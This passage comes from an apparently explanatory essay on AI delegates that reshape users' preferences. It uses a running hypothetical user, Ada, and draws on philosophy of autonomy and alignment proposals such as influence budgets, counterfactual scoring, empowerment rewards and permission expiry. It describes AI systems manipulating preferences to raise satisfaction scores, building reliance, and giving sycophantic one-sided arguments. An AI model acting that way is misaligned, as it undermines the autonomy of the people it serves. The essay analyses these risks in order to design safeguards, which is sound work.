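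Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, objects that a person's reaction to learning how her desires were formed depends on the mind she has now. He uses a standard case of "psychological twins", two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, and a neurologist implanted them in the other against her will. Most people want to say that only the first is autonomous. But the neurologist may also have implanted the standards by which the second twin judges implantation, so she might learn the truth and feel no alienation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a possible regress, in which the reflection that approves a desire would need its own test, and so would any further reflection used to test it.

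Christman admitted in 1993 that a test based on what someone would have done is problematic, because accidental features of the imagined situation can affect the answer. The test still has some use if Ada's contentment rests on a mistake that the records could correct, such as believing that she chose the dal herself. It fails when the influence has also changed her view of being influenced.

### Whether history matters at all

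Some philosophers would consider the neurologist irrelevant. Harry Frankfurt argued that if someone wholeheartedly endorses the desire they act on, and it fits with the rest of their mind, then for moral responsibility "it really does not matter how he got that way". On this view, if Ada is wholeheartedly content, the desires she acts on are fully hers.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, replies with cases of overnight change. In one, a woman has become exceptionally kind through years of effort. While she sleeps, and without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and in the morning she acts on them. Many people feel that she isn't responsible for what she does that morning, even though her new values may fit together perfectly. If they are right, responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have her values.

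Mele lists conditions that together remove responsibility. The person's old values ruled out even wanting to do the act, and the person was responsible for having those values. Then, very recently, manipulators changed those values suddenly and radically, without the person's consent. The person now either can't bring themselves to do otherwise, or could do so only because of values the manipulators supplied. Ada meets hardly any of these conditions. Her preferences changed over two years, the old Ada could easily have imagined letting someone else cook, and she keeps enough of her former outlook to take a decision back. But Mele offers his conditions as sufficient to remove responsibility, so failing to meet them doesn't prove that nothing went wrong.

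Another of his examples shows that responsibility depends on what the manipulators change. Phil is a generous man who believes, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and for once thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny that he is responsible for helping. He would have helped without the surgery, whereas the kind woman would never have killed if she hadn't been manipulated.

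Mele also considers Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a complete set of values. He does not doubt that she is rational or, if she is possible at all, that she can be responsible for her first act. He therefore requires only that a person lack the wrong kind of history, not that they have the right kind. This fits the difference between Ada and a customer who never cared about choosing dinner. Both are now content to let the delegate choose, but Ada used to want to choose for herself, and the delegate displaced that wish.

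Even if Frankfurt were right, his claim would not justify what the company did, because it is about the person who acts, not whoever shaped them. If Ada's present preferences are fully her own, she can authorise tonight's dinner, but it doesn't follow that the company was entitled to give her those preferences. Similarly, the manipulators would have wronged the kind woman whether or not she is responsible for what she does next.

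### When the intervention changes the judge

Economists and lawyers have faced the same difficulty in judging nudges, which steer people by how options are presented, without taking any option away. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. The test is whether people would approve afterwards if they had time to reflect, had all the relevant evidence and made no errors of reasoning.

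The criterion of whether people are better off as judged by themselves works well when they already know what they want, as when a traveller needs a clearer sign to the right platform. It also works for people who want help with self-control. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates these cases from those in which people would be content with either of two nudges, or in which the nudge itself produces their later preferences. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the criterion may give no unique answer for life-changing experiences, since people might be happy whichever way they went. They think that welfare may sometimes settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

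Ada might be glad of the delegate after two years with it, and equally glad to have kept making her own decisions after two years without it. Both versions of her would then say they are better off, so their answers wouldn't help the original Ada choose. Carroll and colleagues define a formal counterpart of this problem, calling a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single way of acting is best by the standards of every version of the person that the AI could bring about.

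People who value making their own decisions pose a further problem for the test, because a nudge may improve their choices and still offend them. Pettigrew suggests also asking whether they are glad that somebody nudged them, so that they can say no even if they are glad they made the choice. This works for most nudges but not for Ada's delegate, which may have removed the wish that would have made her say no.

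The obvious fix is to require a person's consent both before and after their preferences change. In Pettigrew's example, a government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting, and the new parent comes to love the child and prefer parenthood. This person would approve of the nudge afterwards but not beforehand, so requiring consent at both times would rule it out.

However, a person can say yes both times and still be making a mistake. Pettigrew uses the numbers below to illustrate how much someone values each life. In both cases, a person who doesn't adopt keeps their existing values.

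| Case and time | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after becoming a parent. But parenthood makes them value life in general far less, so they exchange a life they would have valued at 120 for one they value at 12.

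Pettigrew therefore proposes that people choose on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. Suppose the present self counts three times as much as the future one. The life as a parent is then worth

happy parent: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free

unhappy parent: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying child-free

By this measure, the unhappy parent should stay child-free, which seems right, and the happy parent should adopt. Pettigrew accepts that a government could legitimately nudge the happy parent to adopt if the weighted values favour it both before and after.

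To see what this implies for Ada, suppose that at first she values a life of deciding at 10 and a life with the delegate at 6. After two years with the delegate, she values life with it at 14. If she never hires it, her values don't change. Let w be the weight she gives her earlier self. The delegate is then worth

6w + 14(1 − w) = 14 − 8w

which exceeds 10 only if w is less than one half. An Ada who gives her present self three times the weight of her future self should turn the delegate down, and one who does the reverse should hire it.

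The circularity returns if the delegate can affect the size of the later number. With three-quarters of the weight on the original Ada, a delegate that made the later Ada value her life with it at 30 would be worth 12, which beats 10. If the later self has any weight at all, a high enough value on her side can outweigh the earlier self's. Pettigrew would let Ada give no weight to a later self whose values she found morally abhorrent, but that exception would hardly cover not caring about dinner.

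Pettigrew has a separate reason for limiting who may reshape people's preferences. Often people haven't decided how much weight to give their future selves, so someone could nudge them first and rely on their approving afterwards. He objects to a government, or another actor with great power over someone's life, shaping that person's ends in this way, though he doesn't think it necessarily violates their autonomy, since they may endorse the result on reflection. He would allow it only with strong evidence that the person would have set their weights in a way that favoured the change both before and after. That evidence might be statistics on what similar people decide when they think it over.

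A company is easier to leave than a government, but a delegate that handles someone's food, money and evenings has considerable power over their life. By Pettigrew's standard, the company would need to know what people who have never had a delegate choose once they have considered that they may lose interest in deciding for themselves.

### Whether Ada's earlier ideals still bind

Ada might try to protect herself by telling the delegate on the first day to keep asking her about the choir, even if she later says she doesn't care. When she does tell it to stop, should it obey the old instruction or the new one?

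Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks for her consent.

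We often think it right to ignore a later request when something impairs the person's judgement. Someone who asks a friend to withhold cigarettes, for example, can't cancel that request in the middle of a craving. But the middle-aged Russian in Parfit's example is lucid, and a lucid person can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit suggests that the Russian's wife may still see herself as bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists.

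This rests on what Parfit calls the Complex View, which holds that a person's survival over time, much like a nation's, consists in connections that can be stronger or weaker. For a person, these are connections of memory, character and intention. When they are weak enough, we may speak of an earlier and a later self. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes the wife's attitude more plausible, not that it proves her right.

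He also quotes a passage by Marcel Proust in which the narrator dreads losing his friends, and dreads even more that he will one day not mind their loss. Ada could dread her own future indifference too. This is a reason to take her first-day instruction seriously, even though by then nobody will be upset if the delegate ignores it.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that Parfit's principles undermine his example of the young Russian. If a promise can't bind a different self, the young Russian had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. His wife has presumably also changed over twenty years, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. And the husband has kept many of his memories, projects and traits, which should give him at least some power to release her from it.

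Beck's last point applies more strongly to Ada. She has lost her interest in deciding but kept her friends, her memories and most of her character, so it would be far-fetched to call her a new self. She can probably cancel her old instruction, though the delegate would have good reason to remind her of it and of why she gave it.

His argument also creates a difficulty for the company. If the company claimed that Ada had become a new self, so that the old Ada's objections to being changed no longer counted, then the old Ada's signature wouldn't bind the new one either. To rely on the consent she gave at the start, the company has to accept that what she wanted then still matters.

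### Agreeing in advance to lose the wish

The signature would carry more weight if the company had told Ada that she would probably stop caring who makes her decisions, and she had agreed to that too. Even then, could she validly consent to losing the wish that might lead her to revoke her consent?

Mill made the classic argument against irrevocable agreements when he discussed slavery. He thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We usually leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but this choice gives up all future liberty, which defeats the reason for respecting it. Mill wrote that freedom can't require that a person should be "free not to be free". He added that once a man is a slave, the fact that he remains one is no longer evidence that he finds the life bearable.

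Ada would keep the liberty Mill's slave gives up, since she could still cancel. She would lose only some of the evidence that her staying provides. Mill's argument therefore doesn't rule out her agreement, but it suggests a limit. If the delegate also made it impossible to leave, or hid the way out, Ada would be close to the slave's position, except that she wouldn't mind it. Mill says his reasons apply well beyond slavery, but that the needs of ordinary life constantly limit them.

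A defender of the delegate could go further and say that knowingly choosing to become someone who delegates is itself an exercise of autonomy. Many people who join monasteries and promise obedience hope to lose the desire to have their own way. Some philosophers deny that a person living under another's authority can be autonomous, however freely they chose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes a drawback of this view, which is that only ways of life approved from a particular moral or political standpoint would count as autonomous. If Ada had said on the first day that she was tired of agonising over menus and wanted help to stop caring, it would be patronising to tell her that she couldn't really have wanted that.

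In that case the reply seems right about how her new attitude began. But the attitude could still stop being autonomous later. Weimer discusses a case of Mele's in which Alice, an addiction specialist, deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to stop, but can't. Alice acquired her craving freely but no longer controls whether she keeps it. Weimer concludes that an attitude is autonomous only if the person both acquires and maintains it autonomously.

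In his 1993 paper, Mele proposed that a person autonomously possesses a desire only if they can get rid of it or don't rationally judge that it would be best to. Alice fails this test because she judges it best to stop and cannot. Ada might pass even if she could never recover her interest in deciding, because she sees no reason to recover it. The delegate could therefore help her pass by keeping her from ever seeing a reason. Her advance agreement counts for more if she can still encounter reasons to reconsider, such as letters from the choir, and would act on them.

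Advance agreement also covers only what the person agreed to. If Ada had asked for help to stop caring about menus, she still wouldn't have agreed to stop caring whether she sees her friends. In fact, she asked for neither, so the defender's reply doesn't apply to her.

### Two tests for an AI system

An informal proposal from an online discussion of AI alignment is to have AI systems rely on informed consent instead of trying to measure and maximise autonomy. Under this proposal, a person consents to an AI doing X if they want X and understand the consequences of the AI doing it. X can be a range of plans with their probabilities, so the person doesn't have to approve every step.

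This would rule out a lot. If handing over her evenings will probably make Ada stop wanting them back, she must understand that before she can consent. But, like someone about to become a parent, she might know that the change is likely and still have little idea what it would be like. She also cannot realistically assess two years of plans when most of them depend on what happens along the way.

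The proposal is also open to the circularity, because it requires Ada to want X but allows the AI to influence whether she does. A delegate could first talk her into wanting to give up her evenings, then explain every consequence accurately and get her informed consent. To prevent this, the definition would have to depend on what she wanted before the delegate began to influence that preference, which may be hard to establish after years of continuous use.

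Kanwal and Tran give endorsement a more formal role. They write τ for the whole course of events, including changes in the person's preferences and beliefs, and θ_T for the person's preferences at the end. Their condition of reflective endorsement is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied the final person is with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that the designer will tolerate. D is high if the final person would prefer some readily available revision of the course of events.

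The condition has a sensible purpose, because people often complain about something at the time and are glad of it later. A system that considered only momentary preferences would never put Ada through a difficult first week of learning to cook. But the condition also lets the delegate succeed by changing Ada until she has no complaints, as does a training objective that uses the final person's scores.

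The phrase "readily available" leaves another gap. Suppose Ada would like to plan her own week again but has lost her records and her confidence in the kitchen. If planning no longer counts as readily available, her wish to do it wouldn't raise D. A delegate could thus meet the condition by making alternatives harder to reach, even if she still wanted them.

In addition to endorsement, Kanwal and Tran require that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences, and that it limit how far and how fast it shifts those preferences. The rule about errors would stop the delegate from winning Ada's approval with false claims. Only the limit on influence could stop it from winning her approval by repeating true claims every evening. Kanwal and Tran accept that, once a model allows preferences to change, designers must make further moral judgements about which changes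 count as improvements.

They mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time. The strictest version would apply the condition to every θ_t from the first day, so that no version of Ada could be seriously dissatisfied with the whole course of events. The delegate could no longer succeed by winning over only the last version of her. But the earliest Ada would have to judge a future that hadn't happened yet, probably from the delegate's own forecast of it. The same rule applied to a school would let a six-year-old who hates lessons veto learning to read.

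## Safeguards that limit influence or ask people to choose again

Ada's approval can't show whether the delegate was entitled to change her, and a rule that allows objections from every earlier self could forbid almost any change. Designers could instead limit how much the delegate may influence her, or ask her to choose again under conditions that make her answer more informative.

### Scores from the person she would have been

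A delegate trained on satisfaction can gain by changing Ada because the changed Ada gives the later scores. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues consider taking the scores from the person as they would have become without the AI:

U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no AI) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The AI's action at step t gets a score under each state of mind θ, weighted by the probability that the person would have been in that state by then if the AI had done nothing.

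Suppose Ada rates a week in which she reviews the delegate's decisions 6 and a week without reviews 1 if she still wants to review them, but 5 and 9 if she has lost interest (these numbers are invented). Without the delegate's influence, there is a 70% chance she would still want to review after a year. A week with reviews is then worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7, and a week without them 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4. The delegate can't raise the 3.4 by talking her out of reviewing, because the 70% is her chance without its influence. Dropping the reviews would score higher only if that chance were below 4/9, or about 44%.

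This objective addresses the first two steps of the claim because it removes the reward for changing Ada's tastes, or her wish to decide, just to make her easier to please. But a delegate could still change her as a side effect, or to achieve something her uninfluenced self would value, as when an AI turns a man into an unhappy poet. The objective would also prevent some welcome changes. If Diana would have stayed on her sofa without the AI trainer, the Diana who hates exercise gives all the scores, so the trainer leaves her there.

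A stricter version lets people score each step by their preferences at the time, but allows only policies that leave their states of mind to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. Under this rule, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Ada's delegate, for example, could hardly order dal, because eating it might make her like it.

### A veto for every version of Ada

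Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing influence if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would be at least as happy with the AI's policy as with inaction. Formally,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

where π is the AI's policy, π₀ is doing nothing, and EU_θ is the expected total score from a person in state of mind θ. Among the policies that pass, the designer chooses one that no other passing policy could improve on for one version of the person without making things worse for another.

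If doing nothing means leaving Ada's current arrangement as it is, the weekly scores above give these results:

| What the delegate might do | Ada who wants to decide | Ada who has lost interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk her out of reviewing | Falls from 6 to 1 | Rises from 5 to 9 | Forbidden |
| Get her to review again | Rises from 1 to 6 | Falls from 9 to 5 | Forbidden |

The rule would have protected Ada's wish to decide if the company had adopted it on the first day, but adopting it now would protect the arrangement that replaced that wish. The result also depends on what doing nothing means. If the delegate stops working by default, Ada would have to plan her own meals, and the delegate could continue without reviews only if the Ada who wants to decide preferred that to having no delegate.

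Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would probably often recommend it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may be too restrictive. They suggest that if no useful action passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. Their evidence for these objectives comes from small constructed examples in which they know how every version of the person would score everything. They found that each of the eight objectives they compared either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious.

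### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran would allow some influence and limit the amount. They compare the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

The function d measures the distance between the two. The AI must keep the sum of these gaps within a budget, and each gap within a separate limit:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

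For example, a company could measure Ada's wish to decide by what she would pay to choose her own dinner. Suppose this amount would stay at 50p without the delegate, but the delegate lowers it to 40p in the first week. If it stays at 40p for two years, the weekly gaps of 10p add up to £10.40. If it returns to 50p after one week, the total is 10p. The budget therefore restricts lasting changes much more than passing ones.

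Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change. As written, it limits how far Ada's preferences are from the baseline at any time, so the delegate could move them the whole permitted distance in one week. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare each week's distance with the previous week's. If the distance measure d treated all preferences alike, a delegate that left Ada's taste in food alone could also apply all the permitted change to her wish to decide. A separate, smaller limit for that wish would target the second step of the claim more directly.

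Nobody seems to have tested such a budget on people, but a theoretical result supports enforcing limits continuously. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that can only talk and a person whose reliance on it grows with use. A cap that holds throughout the relationship limits how much control the person can lose. Checking the adviser's influence only at launch gives no useful guarantee, because reliance can grow afterwards. Checking how far each piece of advice diverts the person isn't enough either, since an adviser can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Ada's delegate could do this by ordering her usual dinner and mentioning how well it knows her. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work, so the result applies to reliance but not to the wish to decide.

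### What to compare her with

All of these limits need a baseline. For Ada, it could be cooking for herself, employing a human assistant, or using a delegate that only follows explicit instructions. The delegate may have greatly weakened her wish to decide compared with cooking for herself, but made no difference compared with employing an assistant. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest it might be a human tutor for an educational system. They also point out that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

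Even with an agreed baseline, nobody can observe how Ada would have turned out without a delegate. The company could ask a random group of new customers to wait and compare them with those who start at once. This would estimate the average effect but not the effect on Ada. It would also become less informative as delegates spread, because the people waiting would have friends who already had one.

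When preferences are hidden, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. This would at least keep differences in the available options from distorting the comparison. But Ada might leave dinner to the delegate because she trusts it more or can't be bothered to change. A budget that counted this as a change in her wish to decide would limit the wrong thing.

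### Permission that runs out

Safeguards can also let the principal withdraw permission. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that delegation is valid only while the user continues to permit it, and that this permission should be specific to a task and easy to withdraw without closing the account. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few systems in the research literature let people edit or revoke permissions they have given, though most commercial agents do.

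Unlike the option to revoke, an expiry date takes effect even if the person never thinks about it. Ada's permission for the delegate to manage her evenings could lapse after six months unless she renewed it. If she did nothing, the decisions would return to her, and the company could no longer treat her silence as consent. An expiry date helps with the last step of the claim, and helps to distinguish inertia from the loss of her wish to decide. It does much less about the loss itself, because if Ada no longer wants to decide, she will renew.

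*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends time limits and checkpoints for renewing permission, but warns that asking too often tires people and leads them to grant broad standing approvals. Having to consider a choice can also make people more willing to give it up, so frequent renewals might weaken the wish they are meant to protect. Ada should probably be asked about the choir once or twice a year and about onions hardly ever, and not when her fridge is empty and she needs dinner in an hour. This is all design advice, and a trial would have to compare people with and without expiry dates, measuring their wish to decide as well as how often they renew.

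Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, proposes a more demanding check. The agent withholds finished work until the person revises the request by changing an assumption, a success criterion, a constraint or a trade-off. Rewording doesn't count. Schrage would use this only for important conflicts, since it would make routine work unbearable. The system would also record how often people depart from the agent's recommendations. Someone who changes one recommendation in 17 is deferring about 94% of the time, which could mean well-placed trust or a loss of interest. Schrage expects people who stop deliberating to report more satisfaction and productivity, and so rejects both as measures of agency. No trial has tested the proposal, and Ada could learn to invent a small change whenever she wanted the agent to release its work on her dinner.

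### Choosing after living with both

To fill in a renewal form, Ada has to compare the delegate with a way of life she may barely remember. The search-engine experiment suggests that a choice means more when the person has recently tried both options. Allcott and colleagues used its results to simulate several policies in the US market for desktop search.

| Simulated situation | Google's share of searches |
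|---|---|
| Current market | 88.9% |
| Chrome users choose when they first install the browser | 87.6% |
| Everyone chooses, with their current beliefs about quality | 89.1% |
| Everyone has correct beliefs, but inertia remains | 79.7% |
| Everyone has correct beliefs and there is no inertia | 75.8% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% |

A choice screen at installation does little because most Chrome users think Google is better and have never had reason to find out otherwise. Correcting their beliefs has a larger effect, but some would still stay with Google out of inertia. Having users try Bing for two weeks before they choose addresses both the mistaken beliefs and the inertia. It lowers Google's share by about 15 percentage points, but the average user gains only six cents a year.

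The six-cent figure assumes that people go through the two-week trial once every six years, when they replace their computer. During the trial, many people have to use a search engine they like less. If they had to repeat it every year, with the same loss each time, the same figures would imply an average loss of about $2.30 a year. Later trials may mostly be a nuisance, since people have already learned something from the first.

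For Ada, the equivalent would be a few months without the delegate, as in Elster's test, followed by a choice with no default. This could correct a mistaken belief that planning meals is miserable, and it would make her contentment better evidence of consent. It would be especially useful for people who have had a delegate since childhood and have never decided these things alone. But the trial would also influence her, so whoever sets its length has some power over her answer. Neither the simulation nor the experiment behind it offers direct evidence about the wish to choose for oneself.

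A break might also reduce Ada's reliance on the delegate. In Oberman's model, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the adviser, ε, changes each round according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the adviser builds it. Suppose δ is 0.05 a week and η is 0.2. Ada's reliance then settles at 80%. Four weeks without the delegate reduce it to about 65%, but four weeks after the delegate returns, it is back to about 75%. With these invented numbers, an occasional break does little unless the delegate also stops encouraging reliance.

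Resetting the relationship often enough can remove the adviser's reason to build reliance. In one of Oberman's examples, the best policy for an adviser rewarded for approval builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. But neither a reset nor a cap restores what the person has already lost, and a delegate that forgot Ada's tastes every two weeks would be much less useful.

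The first days without a delegate might also be misleading. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 191 people could use an AI assistant for some of a series of fraction problems, while 163 worked without one. On problems that everyone solved alone, the people who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as a measure of motivation and persistence rather than ability. If Ada chose after only a weekend of planning her own meals, she might reject it because she was still used to having help. A longer break would be fairer but would take more of her time and effort.

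### Assistants that ask questions

Another safeguard is to change how the delegate behaves in ordinary use. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that an AI that nudges people throughout their lives would amount to "autocomplete for life". If it nudged each person differently, people would also lack the shared experience they need to notice the influence and object to it. Koralus recommends assistants that work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the important questions without trying to convert them to a particular view.

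On this account, a changed opinion is still a person's own if the questions that led to it help them reach a judgement that would survive further relevant questions. Koralus gives the example of someone in a hurry who orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after long reflection. A banner advertising the most popular dishes might make them order something else for fear of missing out, a reason they would reject if they thought about it. Ada's assistant might help her reach a judgement that would survive reflection by asking, before it declines another rehearsal, whether she still wants to see her friends from the choir.

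Questions of this kind might stop the delegate's choices from becoming Ada's tastes by default, and would give her some practice in deciding, but they also take up her time. Koralus accepts that nobody can consider every question, and wants assistants to make it easier to reach good judgements. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends that agents sometimes challenge a request that is safe but ambiguous, such as "handle my evenings".

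Questions can also steer people. Koralus warns that a manipulator can look much like a philosopher. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested the effect of selective questions on simulated shoppers choosing between two products. When the researchers told an AI questioner to leave out an important attribute of a rival product, the shoppers made worse choices by the researchers' measure. A mild commercial incentive had no effect. Because the researchers invented the shoppers' preferences, the study shows that selective questions can do harm, but doesn't show whether shopping assistants ask them.

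Ordinary chatbots don't seem to behave much like tutors. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people said which way they leaned on various decisions, discussed them with an AI, and then decided. The AI gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. An assistant like this would tend to reassure Ada that she was right to stop choosing.

Researchers have begun to build and test alternatives. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes an assistant for lessons on climate change that asks students for evidence, raises counter-arguments and leaves the decision to them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses an experiment with 290 people to compare AI that recommends an answer with AI that only helps people explore the evidence. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes tests of whether assistants can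 help simulated learners without giving them the answer. These studies are about learning and decision quality, and someone could become better at deciding but still not want to do it.

### Rewards for keeping options open

Current training doesn't reliably discourage assistants from taking over. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores an AI's responses during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave higher scores to responses with more potential to disempower the user.

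Some researchers therefore propose rewarding an assistant for increasing people's ability to affect what happens next. They call this ability empowerment, and one standard definition is

C = max I(a; s′)

Here I is the mutual information between a person's actions a and the later state of the world s′, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is taken over all the ways the person might act. Ada's empowerment is high if different instructions from her would lead to very different weeks, whether or not she ever gives them. Making her content with one kind of week wouldn't increase her empowerment. An objective like this gives the delegate no reward for weakening her wish to decide, and would protect her ability to take decisions back.

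Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant with a simplified version of this idea. They used a language model to find how far ahead it could predict the text of human-written programs with enough confidence, then trained the assistant to write only that far. The assistant therefore fills in routine code and returns control when the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often.

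This is encouraging because it shows that people can be happier with an assistant that does less. But the study was small, and Ellis and colleagues measured how useful the assistant was, not whether programmers still wanted to make the decisions it left to them.

A delegate trained with the same method might order Ada's milk and bread automatically but stop before ordering Saturday's dinner. However, it stops where the person is hard to predict. After two years of approving nearly everything, Ada would be easy to predict, so the delegate would rarely stop. The standard definition of empowerment counts options she never uses, but this training method doesn't. Kanwal and Tran's proposal has a similar gap. It gives priority to people's options when the system is uncertain what they want, and the system would be fairly sure what a contented Ada wants.

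Keeping options open has drawbacks too. The delegate might have to buy refundable tickets, or hold Ada's place in the choir when somebody else would like it. If she is sure she won't go back, keeping these options could be a waste.

### Laws and stop commands

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

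Ada's case would probably fall below these thresholds. Her delegate made true remarks about how rarely she changed its decisions, and losing interest in choosing dinner is hard to present as significant harm. The ban might apply if hidden manipulation led her to hand over her savings and lose them. But it covers distorted behaviour, not changed preferences as such. It could deter some severe cases of the claim's first two steps, but it leaves out ordinary ones. Lower thresholds would cover more cases like Ada's, but also much normal advertising and advice.

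Company rules tend to protect a person's power to intervene. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, would require the company's models to accept shutdown. A guaranteed stop command is valuable if the delegate makes a serious mistake or Ada changes her mind, and it interferes little while everything is going well. But it doesn't prevent any of the four steps, and it works only if somebody still wants to use it. The company could also give a friend or a regulator the power to stop the delegate. That person might notice a loss that Ada no longer cares about, but stopping the delegate would overrule her if she had good reasons for leaving her dinners to it.
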